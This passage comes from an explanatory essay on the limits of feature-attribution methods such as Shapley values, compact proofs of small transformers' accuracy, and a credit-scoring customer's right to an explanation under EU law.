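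A feature can have the same attribution in two models whose outputs respond to it differently near the customer's value. Such a pair exists for any two responses if the class of models is flexible enough, as it is for ordinary ReLU networks, and some of the baseline data lie outside that neighbourhood. So if a rule based on attributions has at least an 80 per cent chance of recognising every model whose output rises with the feature there, it also calls some falling models rising at least 80 per cent of the time. A rule that ignored the attributions and answered "rising" at random four times out of five would do just as well.

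This is a worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a family of very simple curves with a random coefficient, and found that the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction between a quarter and a half of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets and tested attributions on 20 examples per network. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing at predicting whether to raise or lower a feature and at detecting whether the network was sensitive to it. Simpler methods based on local sensitivity sometimes did better on tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

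One group of medical researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria for a clinical trial had no effect on survival results. The theorem implies that this inference is not valid in general.

Despite the theorem, Shapley values do divide the difference from the average exactly as the axioms require. The mistake is to use them to answer a different question. For small enough changes to an input, the plain gradient gives the right answer. For larger ones, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model again with altered inputs, and the CJEU in effect suggests the same. A credit agency could recalculate a customer's score with 200 euros more income and tell her the result, which would be more useful to her than an attribution and would not reveal the formula.

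*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a newer result about rankings of features. Suppose two features are almost identical, and two equally accurate models rely on different ones. A faithful ranking puts whichever feature the model relies on first. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, so no ranking that places one of the two features above the other can be both faithful and stable. The paper reports that its proofs were checked by computer. The result matters more to a scientist who wants to know which feature is important in the world than to CK, who needs an explanation of the one model that assessed her. It could also matter to customers if an agency retrained its model every month and gave different reasons each time.

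### Compact proofs

An explanation of a network's inner workings can also shorten a proof of its accuracy. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to output the largest of a few numbers. Four numbers from 0 to 63 give about 16.8 million possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but the proof is long because it must check each input separately.

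These transformers have a single attention layer, which takes a weighted average of information from all positions. They give more weight to larger numbers and copy the number with the most weight to the output. The margin between the right answer's score and a wrong answer's is a weighted average of one contribution per position, plus a term that depends on the last number. For a given largest number and last number, the margin is smallest when all the remaining positions hold the same number, if we ignore small effects of position. A program can therefore check at most 262,144 combinations of three numbers instead of all sequences of four.

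Further simplifications shorten the proof, but each leaves small errors with no usable pattern. The proof must therefore allow for the worst case, in which all the errors add up in the same harmful direction, and this loosens the bound. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to applying the method to larger networks. They also found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore uses the method to test explanations. A program takes the network and a proposed explanation and returns a lower limit on accuracy. This limit is valid even if the explanation is poor, though it will then be low.

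Later in 2024, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues applied the test to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Their explanation led to a proof that ran three times as fast as trying all 14,400 inputs and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks. Earlier explanations of the same kind of network gave no useful bound, so those explanations had probably missed something important. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues extended the approach to a network with an ordinary ReLU layer, which the first transformers lacked.

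Here the explanation is used directly to derive an error bound. The bound requires no sample and has no confidence parameter, because the input distribution is known, with every sequence equally likely. But the tasks are so small that anyone could test every input instead. Nobody can write down the input distribution for a credit model or a language model, and nobody understands a large network as completely as these toy ones.

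### Correct explanations of wrong decisions

The attributions in the credit example add up to 0.6 whether or not the customer goes on to pay her bills. If the model were no better than a coin toss, its Shapley values would still satisfy the axioms. An explanation can expose some errors, such as a payment record that belongs to someone else with the same name. The customer can notice this and object, and the CJEU gives the ability to contest a decision as the main purpose of the right to an explanation. But if the data are correct and the model is bad, she can't tell that from her own explanation, because detecting it requires comparing the model's predictions with what many customers did.

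CK's case supports Kutyniok's call for a mathematical definition of the right to explanation, since the agency gave her a flattering score and a vague remark about equal weights. But an exact definition would not have helped her if the agency had applied it to the wrong calculation. The agency would also have to prove that the calculation it explained was the one behind its decision. A cryptographic commitment to the scoring model, like the one zkLLM uses, could help it do so without revealing the formula.

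Explainability is therefore ahead of error bounds in having axioms that single out one answer for any model, without assumptions about future customers. Those axioms don't address whether the model is right, so they give explainability no lead in showing that it is.

### The terms of an explanation guarantee

Shapley values divide one output among the input features in a way that is guaranteed to satisfy four axioms, and a rate-distortion explanation guarantees that a set of features nearly determines the output. Both guarantees apply to a single output of a fixed model and depend on what it means for a feature to be "absent". A compact proof guarantees a minimum accuracy for one network on a known distribution. Finding exact Shapley values or the smallest relevant set generally takes too much computation, but estimating a Shapley value or checking a proposed set takes thousands of model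 runs. Anyone who can run the model and has the data that define "absent" can repeat these estimates and checks, but a compact proof also requires the weights. CK had no access to the model, so she had to rely on a court to find out whether her explanation was true.
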